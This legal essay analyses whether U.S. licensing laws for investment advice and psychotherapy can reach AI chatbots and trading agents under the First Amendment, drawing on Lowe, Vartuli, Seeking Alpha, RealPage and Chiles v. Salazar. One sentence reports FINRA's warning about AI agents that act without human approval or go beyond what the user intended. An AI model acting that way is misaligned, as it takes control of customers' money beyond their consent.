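White's approach would have left the SEC with more power over newsletters than the majority's did. He considered Lowe an adviser, so the agency could still have applied the Act's rules on fraud and reporting to him, whereas the majority held that the Act did not cover him. If courts applied White's reasoning to AI, a legislature could still punish a chatbot's developer for defrauding users, even if it could not require the developer to have a licence.

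White's concurrence, an opinion by three justices, binds no other court. It became the usual starting point because the majority had interpreted only one statute, and judges reviewing other licensing laws needed a constitutional answer. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois recounted a 1999 dispute over commodity advisers in *SEC v. Park* (2000). The commodities statute covered impersonal advice too, so the judge in that dispute could not exclude publishers from it as Stevens had done, and turned to White's concurrence for guidance. White's test is also easy to apply to other occupations because he built it from examples in law and medicine. It remains influential even though the Supreme Court said in 2018 that it had never recognised professional speech as a separate category.

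### Stock tips after *Lowe*

Publishers who fall outside the registration rules must still obey other securities laws. In *SEC v. Wall Street Publishing Institute* (1988), the D.C. Circuit considered *Stock Market Magazine*, which had a circulation of about 15,000. Each of its feature articles covered one company and only praised it. The companies or their publicists wrote many of the articles, and featured companies regularly bought reprints and advertisements. According to the court, the managing editor encouraged them to advertise in a different issue from their article to avoid "unseemliness". After *Lowe*, the SEC dropped its claims under the Advisers Act but kept pressing one under a separate law, which requires publishers to disclose what they receive from a company, underwriter or dealer for describing a security.

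The appeals court held that a judge could order the magazine to disclose payments for reprints and advertisements if companies had made them in exchange for coverage. It would not allow an order to disclose that the companies had supplied the articles, because that would involve the SEC and the courts in editing. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* quotes the court as calling speech about buying and selling securities "a distinct category of communications", over which the government has at least as much power as it has over commercial speech. In 2014 the same court backed away from a broad reading of that statement because it feared that Congress could regulate protected speech in the guise of securities law. The narrower holding on payments for coverage still stands, and it would matter to a developer that took money from a fund company to have its chatbot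 recommend the fund.

The adviser in *Park* was more like a chatbot, because he answered questions. Yun Soo Oh Park, who called himself Tokyo Joe, sold stock tips through a website that had 3,800 subscribers by May 1999. Members received his daily picks by e-mail and could question him in a chat room, for which he later charged an extra $100 a month. The SEC accused him of fraud, though not of failing to register. In one of the SEC's examples, Park bought 16,000 shares of a company called Vialink on a Friday. The following Monday he placed an order to sell, recommended the stock to his members one minute later, and sold all his Vialink shares at a profit that day. The closing price rose from $7.38 to $8.50.

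Park asked the judge to dismiss the Advisers Act claims because he gave everyone the same picks, but the judge refused. He thought the e-mails to individual accounts and the answers to individual questions might count as personalised advice, and that Park might also have been tailoring his advice to the kind of person who joins a stock-picking site. Neither suggestion is very convincing. A tip does not become personal because it arrives by e-mail, and every specialist magazine is written for a certain kind of reader. The judge had stronger grounds for doubting that the publications were bona fide, since the SEC alleged that Park was secretly selling what he told others to buy.

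The judge was ruling only on allegations, which never went to trial. Park settled without admitting or denying them. He agreed to give up about $325,000 and pay about $430,000 in penalties, according to Investment Executive's *SEC settles with Internet advisor*. The SEC also had him link to the court order from his home page for thirty days.

The most recent of these rulings was better for publishers. Seeking Alpha runs a website with more than 200,000 paying subscribers, who get articles and ratings such as "Strong Buy" for thousands of stocks. Subscribers who link their brokerage accounts also get alerts about the stocks they own, including warnings that a holding is "at high risk of performing badly". Two subscribers sued to get their fees back, arguing that the company was an unregistered adviser and that their contracts were therefore void.

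In *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha* (2024), Judge Victor Marrero of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the subscribers' complaint. He held that Seeking Alpha's alerts "merely allow the subscriber to filter generally available content". Any subscriber who looked up the same stock would find the same rating, and sending that rating to someone who owned the stock did not make it personal. The subscribers also argued that the site had no regular circulation because it published whenever news broke. Marrero answered that requiring a fixed schedule would exclude virtually every modern financial news organisation. He distinguished the site from a publisher that had sent trading instructions directly to its subscribers' brokers and that the SEC had treated as an adviser in 2006.

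The decision is a trial court's reading of one complaint, which the judge allowed the subscribers to amend. The law firm Katten, in *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*, finds it somewhat reassuring for sites with customisable features but advises auto-trading platforms and providers of model portfolios to remain careful. Marrero distinguished *Park* because of the alleged manipulation and did not mention the chat room, so the two decisions leave open whether honest answers to one subscriber's questions are personalised advice.

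### Two questions to a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and its developer has not registered with the SEC. One subscriber asks whether index funds, which hold all or most of the stocks in a market index, usually do better than individually picked stocks. Another says she is 41, earns $62,000 a year, owes $9,000 on credit cards and has $15,000 in savings. She asks what she should buy.

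The developer needs the publisher's exclusion only if it meets the basic definition of an adviser. It does receive compensation, though it may argue that it is not in the business of advising on securities, because most of its users' conversations are about something else. But SEC staff guidance from 1987 treats people as being in that business if they give specific investment advice more than rarely, and a popular chatbot probably does so every day. Shares in an index fund are securities, so even the answer to the first subscriber might count.

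Both answers look bona fide if the developer has no financial interest in what its users buy. That would change if a fund company were paying for recommendations. The state could also point out that Stevens described Lowe as engaged "solely in the publishing business", which is not true of a company that sells a general assistant.

The answer about index funds is impersonal, and a magazine could print it. If the chatbot does what the second subscriber asked, its answer is personalised advice. A sensible reply might tell her to pay off her cards, keep most of the remaining $6,000 as cash for emergencies, and put any later savings into a particular fund, with each step depending on her figures. If the chatbot only explained how people generally weigh debt against investment and left the decision to her, the reply would be closer to a magazine article, though she might find it less useful.

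The requirement of general and regular circulation does not fit either answer. Each reply goes to one reader, once, so a court that looked at the individual reply would find no circulation. If the court looked at the whole service instead, it would find something on sale to anyone and available all day, which is probably regular enough under Marrero's reading.

The first subscriber's case is clear under White's test. The chatbot has not taken on her affairs and does not claim to decide anything for her, so a law requiring a licence for that answer would regulate speech. The second subscriber's case is harder. The chatbot's developer would stress White's word "personally", because the chatbot does not control her money and nobody at the company knows she exists. But White also asked what the speaker purports to do, and a program that tells her to put her savings into a named fund purports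 to exercise judgment for her. The state has the better argument, because the developer's reading would let a human adviser avoid the licensing laws by delivering the same advice through software.

A developer that denied exercising any judgment for the second subscriber would also weaken its claim that the chatbot's answers are the developer's own expression. The developer might do better to rely on her right to receive the advice. White did not consider whether a client has a First Amendment interest in hearing from an unlicensed adviser, so his opinion is of little help to courts on that argument.

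### Advice that is different for everyone

In 1940 a firm could print one newsletter for thousands of readers or advise a few clients individually. A chatbot serves as many people as a publisher does and can write each of them a different answer.

The boundary between a publication and personalised advice is hard to find once software can tailor its answers to each user. Suppose a magazine prints a table suggesting what share of their savings people should hold in stocks at each age. A reader who looks up her own age has used a filter, in Marrero's sense, and the table remains impersonal. The same is true if the magazine adds columns for income. Ten more questions would make the table too large to print, but a website could still calculate each visitor's entry from a fixed formula. A chatbot goes further, because it can take account of anything the user mentions, such as a sick parent or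 a plan to move abroad.

It would be better to draw the line by asking whether the answer would have been materially different for someone in other circumstances than by asking whether the content existed before the user asked for it. The first test is closer to what Stevens meant by advice "attuned" to a client's needs. The second would turn almost any chatbot conversation about investing into personalised advice. Marrero noted that the plaintiffs did not claim that any rating or warning was "created specifically for Plaintiffs and delivered only to them". Taken literally, those words describe nearly everything a chatbot writes, including the answer about index funds. Even the better test can be hard to apply to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. If the first subscriber had spent weeks discussing her debts with it, those debts might affect its answer to her general question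 without her noticing.

The reasons for the distinction do not settle the matter either. Stevens thought that publications sold on the open market do not pose the dangers of fraud and overreaching in the same way as personal communications. A newsletter's rivals and critics can read it and point out a bad recommendation. A chatbot's reply is private, so the same bad recommendation could reach thousands of people before anyone saw a pattern. People may also confide in a chatbot as they would in an adviser. These points favour regulation. But requiring developers to register before their chatbots could discuss investing would restrict a great deal of honest general information, which is what White objected to in Lowe's case. Many of the people who lost access to that information would be unable to afford an adviser.

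A law requiring a licence for AI investment advice would be easier to defend under the First Amendment if it covered only recommendations based on a user's own circumstances. A law that covered every answer about investing would also reach general questions about index funds, and would look much like a licensing requirement for newsletters. Developers might respond to the narrower law by having their chatbots turn away users who ask for personal advice. That loss would count against the law to the extent that courts protect people's right to receive information.

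### What the securities regulators have said

The SEC already accepts that software can give personalised advice. Robo-advisers, which ask customers about their age, income and tolerance for risk and then choose a portfolio, register as investment advisers. An SEC rule tightened in 2024 covers firms whose websites or apps use algorithms to generate advice from personal information that clients supply. That description fits the second subscriber's conversation well. But the rule determines which advisers may register with the SEC instead of with a state, and does not define who is an adviser.

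The SEC has been reluctant to write special rules for AI. In 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The head of its investment management division has since told advisers not to wait for AI guidance (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026). The SEC has also created a new post covering AI and examinations (Nicodemus, *By creating a new AI and exams position*, 2026).

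Misra (2026) writes in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face* that regulators are reminding advisory firms of their existing duties of loyalty and disclosure. Shaw (2026) writes in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on how humans should oversee the AI they use.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, similarly told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, so a brokerage is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned firms about AI agents that act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended.

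FINRA's communications rules raise the same difficulty as the publisher's exclusion, because each chatbot reply goes to one customer, though the chatbot may serve thousands. The rules treat a message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days as a retail communication, and a message to 25 or fewer as correspondence, which has lighter requirements. FINRA has said that a chatbot's messages could be either, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them.

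All of this concerns firms that the SEC and FINRA already supervise. Neither appears to have said whether the developer of a general-purpose chatbot is an investment adviser, and FINRA has no authority over a developer that is not a member. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice given through AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. They were particularly concerned about agents that trade for retail brokerage customers, and asked about AI developers' accountability as well as brokers' duties. Unlike Lowe, an agent that can place the trades it recommends has authority over its customer's money.

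## Software that tells its user what to do

Companies sold software that gave trading instructions long before AI agents could place trades. Some of it covered futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Most people who sell advice on futures must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and in the mid-1990s the agency began enforcing that rule against financial publishers and software sellers. Several argued that the First Amendment protected what they sold.

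### A program that customers were supposed to obey

In 1989 AVCO Financial began selling Recurrence, a system for trading Swiss franc futures. AVCO's owner, Anthony Vartuli, had developed the system with a colleague. The first two versions were books and the next three were computer programs, one of which cost $4,500. A customer connected the program to a live feed of market prices, and it told the customer when to buy, when to sell and where to take profits. Customers who did not want to place the orders themselves could use a broker from AVCO's list.

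AVCO told customers in its advertisements to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and warned that they would need a "lack of ego". It also claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without disclosing that the trades were simulated. Customers who actually traded on the signals lost substantial sums. The CFTC sued for fraud and failure to register, and won on both claims. The trial judge ordered AVCO and Vartuli to give up about $700,000 in profit and barred them from advising on futures unless they registered.

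Vartuli appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The fraud claims were easy to decide because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Judge Sack's opinion in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000) also upheld a rule requiring sellers to print a disclaimer next to simulated results.

Registration was harder. *Lowe* could not help Vartuli, because the commodities statute excludes publishers only if their trading advice is "solely incidental" to their business, and Recurrence was AVCO's main business. The court also held that the signals lacked "general and regular dissemination", since the program produced them only when the market moved in certain ways. It took that point from a Fifth Circuit decision about nearly identical software. (Judge Marrero read the securities statute's similar wording more generously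 in *Seeking Alpha*.)

Sack accepted much of Vartuli's constitutional argument. He wrote that making people register before engaging in protected speech is a prior restraint. He doubted that the signals were personalised advice, because AVCO knew nothing about its customers' finances. He was also not convinced that they were commercial speech, because they guided users' investments and did more than propose a sale. If the signals had been protected speech, the CFTC would have had great difficulty defending the registration rule.

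But Sack concluded that Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not the kind of speech the First Amendment protects. The customer was supposed to be an "automaton" who acted on the signals without making any decision of his own. AVCO had not sold it as a newsletter or a course. In his view, the usual reasons for protecting speech, such as the pursuit of truth or personal autonomy, did not apply to a signal used in that way. Sack saw no relevant difference between Recurrence, whose signals a person carried out, and a system whose signals triggered trades electronically.

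### What the court left protected

The court upheld the finding that AVCO had broken the law by failing to register, but it sent the injunction back to the trial judge to be narrowed. The original order would have stopped Vartuli from publishing Recurrence without registering even if he sold it purely as academic commentary on the markets. The new order could cover only systems for automatic trading. Sack acknowledged that some customers had probably used Recurrence as a source of information, and that its output to them may well have been protected speech. He did not decide whether the CFTC could ever require registration for a version sold that way.

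Sack did not mean to suggest that all orders lack protection, including those that officers give soldiers, diners give waiters, and religious leaders give their followers. He wanted courts to examine each case carefully before denying protection. One of the other two judges on the panel joined him. The third agreed with the result but thought the court should have avoided the constitutional questions.

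The reasoning relies heavily on AVCO's advertising and much less on what its customers did. AVCO had complained at trial that the CFTC's evidence of losses came from people who had not followed the system, so at least some customers may have been using their own judgment. Sack in effect treated an advertising slogan as a description of the product, even though AVCO had lied in its advertisements. Still, AVCO was badly placed to object, because it had promised customers that they did not need to think.

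### Publishers who won

Other sellers of trading advice had already done better. Frank Taucher, Stephen Briese and Robert Miner published newsletters, manuals, websites and software about futures. Publishing without registration was a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Briese stopped selling CrossCurrent, a program he had written that produced buy and sell signals for pairs of currencies, because he feared the registration law.

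Judge Urbina ruled for the publishers in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), after a three-day trial in Washington. He applied Justice White's test from *Lowe* and found that the publishers did not exercise judgment on anyone's behalf. Everyone who entered the same prices into CrossCurrent got the same recommendation. The program could not place a trade, and its users had to use their own skill and knowledge to interpret its output. Urbina wrote that the publishers' business was "the selling of ideas, not the trading of commodity futures". He held that the registration requirement was a prior restraint and unconstitutional as applied to them. He was particularly troubled that the CFTC could refuse to register someone for "moral turpitude".

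Commodity Trend Service, a publisher that sold books, faxed updates and a telephone line with "hot picks", challenged the same rule in Chicago. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit revived its lawsuit in *Commodity Trend Service, Inc. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998). Judge Flaum compared the company's publications to restaurant reviews, which are not commercial speech because they recommend a restaurant without offering to sell the reader dinner. On the evidence so far, the company's advice about which futures to buy was not commercial speech either. In 1999 the trial judge held that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission could not require the company to register. According to a U.S. Department of Justice letter (2000), that judge's definition of impersonal advice included computer software that made specific recommendations to buy or sell.

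In March 2000, without conceding the constitutional point, the CFTC exempted advisers from registration if they neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to particular clients, and it planned to drop its appeals. The exemption does not depend on whether the seller tells customers to obey the advice. Under its wording, the seller of a program like Recurrence might qualify today, unless the arrangement with the brokers counted as directing accounts.

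In its second decision, *Commodity Trend Service, Inc. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000), the Seventh Circuit held that impersonal advisers such as Commodity Trend Service must still obey the rules against fraud, though they owe their readers no fiduciary duty. Flaum warned that punishing opinions would raise more serious constitutional problems than punishing statements that evidence could prove false. A regulator could therefore act more easily against a chatbot that invented a fund's past returns than against one that gave an overly optimistic forecast of the fund's future.

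CrossCurrent and Recurrence gave the same sort of output, but their sellers got opposite results in court. Urbina had distinguished an early ruling in the AVCO case because the company also advised customers by telephone and arranged for brokers to trade for them. Sack decided the appeal fifteen months later without relying on either fact. Urbina used White's test, which concerns the relationship between an adviser and a client. Sack's test is easier to apply to software because it concerns what happens between the output and the user's action.

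### The software that recommends rents

A New York case raises similar questions about a law aimed at software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that analyses rental data and recommends what to charge. Since 2022, tenants and government agencies have accused the company and its customers of using the software to fix prices. In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban the use of pricing algorithms to set residential rents, according to Multifamily Dive (2026). The law, as quoted by Newsday, covers software that "recommends rental prices, lease renewal terms, ideal occupancy levels". It forbids landlords to adjust rents based on those recommendations. RealPage sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, the following month.

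RealPage argued that New York's rental pricing law violates the First Amendment "by banning advice", as Perlman (2026) put it in *RealPage Defends Case Challenging NY Rental Pricing Law*. The company called the law content based because it singles out the subject of rents, and viewpoint based because it restricts "profit-oriented speech". The second claim is weak because the law also covers the software's recommendations to cut rent. New York replied that it was regulating anticompetitive conduct, and that even if the law did touch speech, it was aimed at what computer code does.

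RealPage and New York each wrote to the judge after the Supreme Court decided *Chiles*, the talk therapy case, in March 2026. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes the letters. RealPage wrote that under *Chiles* a law about giving advice is content based, and that a state cannot escape strict scrutiny by calling advice conduct. New York answered that a law is not subject to strict scrutiny if it restricts speech only because the speech is integral to unlawful conduct. It added that counselling, unlike conspiring to restrain trade, is generally lawful.

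On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni suspended the part of the law that stops landlords from setting rents based on the software's recommendations. She held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them, and that the ban would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, according to Devlin in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws*. She called the decision a "close call" and thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. She does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

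The decision is provisional, but it gives AI companies a ruling that treats a program's output as speech, which Judge Conway declined to give in *Garcia*. The label "commercial speech" is harder to defend, because RealPage is not offering to rent anyone a flat, just as Commodity Trend Service was not offering to sell anyone a futures contract. Sack warned in *Vartuli* that most financial journalism would lose protection if courts called speech commercial because it concerns economic interests. His remarks may not bind Caproni, because he went on to hold that the signals were not protected speech at all. But if an appeals court followed them, New York would have to satisfy strict scrutiny unless it persuaded the court that the law regulates conduct.

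New York's argument that its law regulates conduct can hold even if landlords don't follow the software's recommendations automatically. A cartel's agreement is illegal even if its members think carefully before charging the agreed price. The argument depends on whether competing landlords coordinate through the software's recommendations. Laws in California and Connecticut address that coordination more directly. California's law forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. Connecticut's covers software that sets rents using competitors' non-public data.

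### An explanation, an instruction and an order

*Vartuli* and *Taucher* together suggest a distinction between output that a person weighs and output that a person or machine simply carries out. Suppose a state required a licence for any software that guides its users' trading, and the software gave every user the same guidance, so that none of it was personalised advice.

A chatbot might explain that airline shares often fall when oil becomes more expensive, because fuel is a large part of an airline's costs. A reader can check the claim, doubt it or decide that the market has already taken it into account. Sack left this kind of information protected, and a state could not easily defend requiring a licence to provide it.

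If an app displays the word "Sell" next to the name of an airline, a court could not decide the case by the length of the message, because CrossCurrent and Recurrence both produced output of this kind. It would have to look at how the developer markets the app and what else a user can do with it. A general chatbot that answers "Sell" because its user asked for one word is more like CrossCurrent, since the user can ask for its reasons, which may or may not be persuasive. An app whose developer promises that users never need to understand the market is more like Recurrence.

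An AI agent sends a brokerage's computer an order to sell forty airline shares, and the computer executes it without anyone reading it first. This is the easiest of the three cases for the state, because Sack used electronic triggers as his example of something that plainly was not protected speech. A rule that limited the size of such orders, or required the customer's approval, would regulate trades. The agent may also tell its customer why it distrusts airlines, and a law against that explanation would restrict speech, whatever else the agent can do.

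A developer might object that its agent only carries out the customer's wishes. A CFTC commissioner quoted in the National Law Review made a similar point about ordinary trading software. She wrote that a company probably does not need to register if its software collects signals from elsewhere and submits orders using settings the trader chose, because the advice does not come from the company. That reasoning would cover an agent told to sell if the price falls below $30, but not one told to "look after my savings", which has to decide what to sell.

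### People who obey without being told to

The distinction works less well when users could weigh an answer but don't. Someone who has had good advice from a chatbot for a year may stop checking it, even though its developer warns users that it makes mistakes. If a court looked at what users actually do, the chatbot's answers to that person would resemble Recurrence's signals. But under that test, a source would lose protection by earning its readers' trust. Some voters copy a newspaper's list of endorsements onto their ballots, and nobody thinks this turns the list into conduct. *Once in Doubt* (2000), a case note in the *Yale Law Journal*, makes the related point that advice does not become personal merely because its readers might follow it.

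Emergencies raise the same difficulty. A person who asks a chatbot how to stop heavy bleeding should press on the wound at once, without stopping to evaluate the advice. The answer is an instruction that the user follows almost mechanically, yet it conveys the same information as a page in a first aid manual.

Looking only at what the developer tells users has the opposite fault, because a developer could gain protection by adding a disclaimer in small print. Courts need not take such a disclaimer at face value. AVCO included one in its promotional materials but introduced it by saying that the CFTC required it on all market literature, and Sack concluded that the company had designed it so that customers would not take it seriously. A court could be equally sceptical of a developer that tells users to decide for themselves but gives them an app with one large button marked "Accept".

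An app's design is probably better evidence of whether its users exercise their own judgment than its small print or their habits. The SEC raised concerns about design in the proposal on predictive technology that it withdrew in 2025. As Tadj recounts in *Algorithms in Finance*, the agency thought that features such as push notifications could lead people to trade more often and take more risks in apps that let them trade instantly. A state could require a pause between a recommendation and a trade, whatever the recommendation was. That would be easier to defend than requiring a licence to make the recommendation, and it would give users time to exercise the judgment that the court in *Vartuli* found missing.

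A general-purpose chatbot also complicates the remedy. The Second Circuit could distinguish Recurrence as a trading system from Recurrence as commentary because AVCO chose how to sell it. The same chatbot may explain futures to a student, tell a hurried trader to sell, and place an order for a third customer within the same minute. If a state required a licence for the whole service because of the third customer, it would also be licensing what the student reads. A rule that covered only the connection to the brokerage would be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

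## Licensed professions and laws against AI therapy

Illinois and Nevada have barred companies from offering psychotherapy through AI. States license psychotherapists as they do surgeons, but psychotherapy, unlike surgery, may consist entirely of conversation. Whether the First Amendment allows these bans therefore depends partly on how far a state can regulate people who talk for a living. The U.S. Supreme Court changed the law on that question in 2018 and again in March 2026.

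### The old theory of professional speech

Before 2018, several federal appeals courts gave reduced protection to professional speech, which is what members of a licensed profession say to clients as part of their work. The courts relied partly on Justice White's concurrence in *Lowe*, in which he considered whom a state may require to hold a licence, but they also let states control what licence holders said. In *King v. Governor of New Jersey* (2014), the Third Circuit agreed that a therapist's words to a client are speech, but it applied only intermediate scrutiny to New Jersey's ban on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation and upheld the ban.

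The theory reflects a real difference between patients and newspaper readers, since patients usually cannot tell good medical advice from bad and go to a professional for that reason. But judges found it easy to extend, and in 2013 the Fourth Circuit applied it to a Virginia fortune-teller. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit ruled against Ronald Hines, a Texas vet who had answered pet owners' questions online for ten years. According to the Institute for Justice (2024), the law firm that represented him, the court held that the First Amendment did not protect his advice because licensing rules governed it.

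The Supreme Court rejected the theory in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. California had required pregnancy clinics to give clients certain notices, and argued that its law deserved lenient review because it covered only professional speech. The Court found that California had offered no persuasive reason to treat such speech as a separate category. The appeals courts had defined professionals as people who provide personalised services under a state licence, which would have let a state weaken any group's speech rights by requiring its members to get licences.

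Under *NIFLA*, a state may still require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in its commercial speech, and it may still regulate professional conduct even if doing so incidentally burdens speech. Neither exception depends on the speaker being a professional.

States soon used the exception for conduct to defend laws that the old theory would have protected. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld Washington's ban on conversion therapy for minors, reasoning that it regulated a treatment. The Eleventh Circuit had rejected that argument in 2020 in a case about a similar ban in Boca Raton, Florida. The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

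### What Colorado forbade

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who only talks to her clients, without prescribing medicine or using physical techniques. According to her complaint, some of her young clients are content with their sexual orientation or gender identity and want help with their families or social lives. Others want to reduce same-sex attraction or to feel at ease with the sex of their bodies. She wanted to help both groups reach their own goals.

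A 2019 Colorado law prevented her from helping the clients who wanted to change. It bars licensed counsellors from any "practice or treatment" that attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. It expressly allows counsellors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing gender transition. Anyone may complain to a state board, which can fine counsellors, put them on probation or take away their licences. Colorado defended the law with evidence that conversion therapy is associated with depression and suicide attempts.

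Chiles brought an as-applied challenge and asked for a preliminary injunction. She accepted that Colorado could ban electric shocks and other physical methods, and objected only to the law's effect on her conversations. The trial judge and the Tenth Circuit refused the injunction, reasoning that the law regulated "therapeutic modalities", affected speech only incidentally and therefore needed to pass only rational-basis review.

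The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority.

### Why treatment by talking is still speech

Colorado argued that Chiles's sessions were conduct because they were a medical treatment. Gorsuch answered that a court must ask what the law does in the case before it, and that Chiles only speaks in her sessions. He reasoned that her words remain speech even if a state can also accurately call them a treatment.

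Colorado also argued that its law covered many treatments and applied to speech only occasionally. Gorsuch thought this misunderstood the rule on speech incidental to conduct, which does not depend on how much of what a law covers is speech. He asked whether Chiles's words were tied to a separate unlawful act, or whether the state's reasons were unrelated to her message.

Chiles's advice was not part of any separate offence, because her clients could lawfully try to change their own behaviour. Colorado's lawyer had conceded that life coaches and other people without a licence could lawfully give the same advice. The state objected to Chiles's sessions because of what she would say in them. Gorsuch warned that if talk therapy counted as speech incidental to conduct, a government could say the same of teaching or protesting.

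Colorado's law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let a counsellor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. The majority held that neither rational-basis review nor intermediate scrutiny is strict enough for such a law.

This reasoning would not protect an AI system that did more than converse. If a system also renewed prescriptions or adjusted the dose on an insulin pump, a state could regulate those acts as it regulates a doctor's, even if the system explained them to the patient.

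### Licensing, informed consent and malpractice

Under *NIFLA*, states could still argue that a kind of professional speech should get less protection because they had a long tradition of regulating it. Colorado claimed a long tradition of preventing substandard care, citing licensing laws, informed-consent laws and malpractice suits. Gorsuch refused to combine the three into one broad power to regulate bad advice, and distinguished each from the ban on conversion therapy.

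Licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications, such as training, that a person needs before practising. The state's interest in those qualifications does not automatically allow it to choose a professional's opinions. Gorsuch added that licensing counsellors is fairly new, since the first state law to do so apparently dates from 1976.

Informed-consent laws require doctors to explain a procedure and its risks. They regulate speech that accompanies a physical act, which would be an assault without the patient's consent, and they usually require only factual and uncontroversial information. Colorado was silencing an opinion, and Chiles's words accompanied no physical act.

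Malpractice law punishes professionals for bad advice, but patients must prove that the professional breached a duty of care and that the breach injured them. Gorsuch thought these requirements leave room for honest disagreement. Colorado could discipline Chiles without showing that she had harmed anyone. Malpractice law also sometimes lets patients consent to a departure from the usual standard of care, but Colorado's law did not let Chiles's clients do so.

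The Court reversed the Tenth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for stricter review. It did not itself grant the injunction or decide whether Colorado could justify applying the law to talk therapy, and Chiles had never challenged the ban on physical techniques. *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026), by the law firm MG+M, therefore overstates the decision when it says the Court struck down the statute.

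*Chiles* also helps a company selling AI therapy less than it may seem to. Chiles herself had a licence and did not object to needing one, so the Court had to decide only what a state may forbid a licensed counsellor to say, not whom a state may require to hold a licence. Gorsuch's description of licensing laws suggests that he finds rules about qualifications easier to accept, but his remark about 1976 would make it hard for a state to claim a long tradition of licensing therapists specifically.

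### Health rules that take no side

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about laws that regulate speech by its content but don't favour a viewpoint. She imagined the reverse of Colorado's law, a ban on therapy that affirms a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and thought it would be just as suspect. She wrote that a viewpoint-neutral health rule would raise a "different and more difficult question". Medical care usually involves talking, so rules about care will often refer to what a doctor says, and many of them pose little risk of the government suppressing ideas. Kagan suggested that strict scrutiny might not apply to such rules but left the question for a later case.

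A ban on AI therapy seems to be this kind of rule, because it applies whatever the chatbot advises. A state could argue that it does not object to any idea about depression and only wants a qualified person to deliver the treatment.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have applied no heightened scrutiny even to Colorado's law. She agreed that the law restricted Chiles's speech. But she read *NIFLA* to mean that a restriction is "incidental" if it is a by-product of regulating medical treatment, whether the treatment consists of words or physical acts. She relied mainly on a 1992 decision that let Pennsylvania require doctors to give women certain information before an abortion.

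Jackson also thought medical standards cannot be neutral. A state can forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less without having to treat the opposite advice the same way. In her view, patients want competent treatment from a professional, not a debate. She feared the decision might protect counsellors who harm patients through cruel or incompetent talk and leave speech-only treatments "effectively unregulatable".

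Jackson's strongest point is that the majority makes a state's power depend on the method of treatment. A state can ban a useless drug for depression fairly easily, but must meet a much harder test to ban useless talk therapy for the same illness. Malpractice law fills only part of this gap, because it applies only after someone has been injured. But Jackson's approach would give great weight to whatever most doctors currently believe. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, and Gorsuch pointed out that a law of that era against affirming gay clients would probably have survived under her reasoning. She replied that a legislature can change its law when medical opinion changes.

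Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson appear open to a milder test for neutral health rules. The other six justices repeated the general rule that content-based laws get strict scrutiny and did not address Kagan's question. A state would also have to adapt Jackson's reasoning to use it against a chatbot. She defined professional medical speech as what a health professional says within a relationship with a patient, and justified regulating it by the duties that come with that relationship. A chatbot has no such duties, though a state could argue that this is a reason to keep it out of the profession altogether.

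### Giving advice without a licence

Three cases about other occupations come closer to the question that *Chiles* left open. Courts have used a different test in each.

Upsolve, a non-profit group, wanted to train people who are not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. New York has a simple form for answering these lawsuits, but many people need help with it. The state treats one-on-one advice about the form as the unauthorised practice of law, which is a crime. In 2022 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the state from acting against Upsolve. In September 2025 the Second Circuit vacated that order. It held that New York's rules regulate speech but are content neutral, so intermediate scrutiny applies, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*.

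According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026), the Second Circuit reasoned that the rules target the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of legal advice and no particular viewpoint. That reasoning is open to doubt, because a law can be content based without favouring a viewpoint, and an official would have to know what a volunteer said to tell whether it was legal advice or a tip about budgeting. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court treated a ban on expert advice to terrorist groups as content based, partly because it depended on whether the advice drew on specialised knowledge. New York's best answer is the Court's 2022 decision about signs in Austin, which treated a rule as content neutral even though an inspector had to read a sign to apply it.

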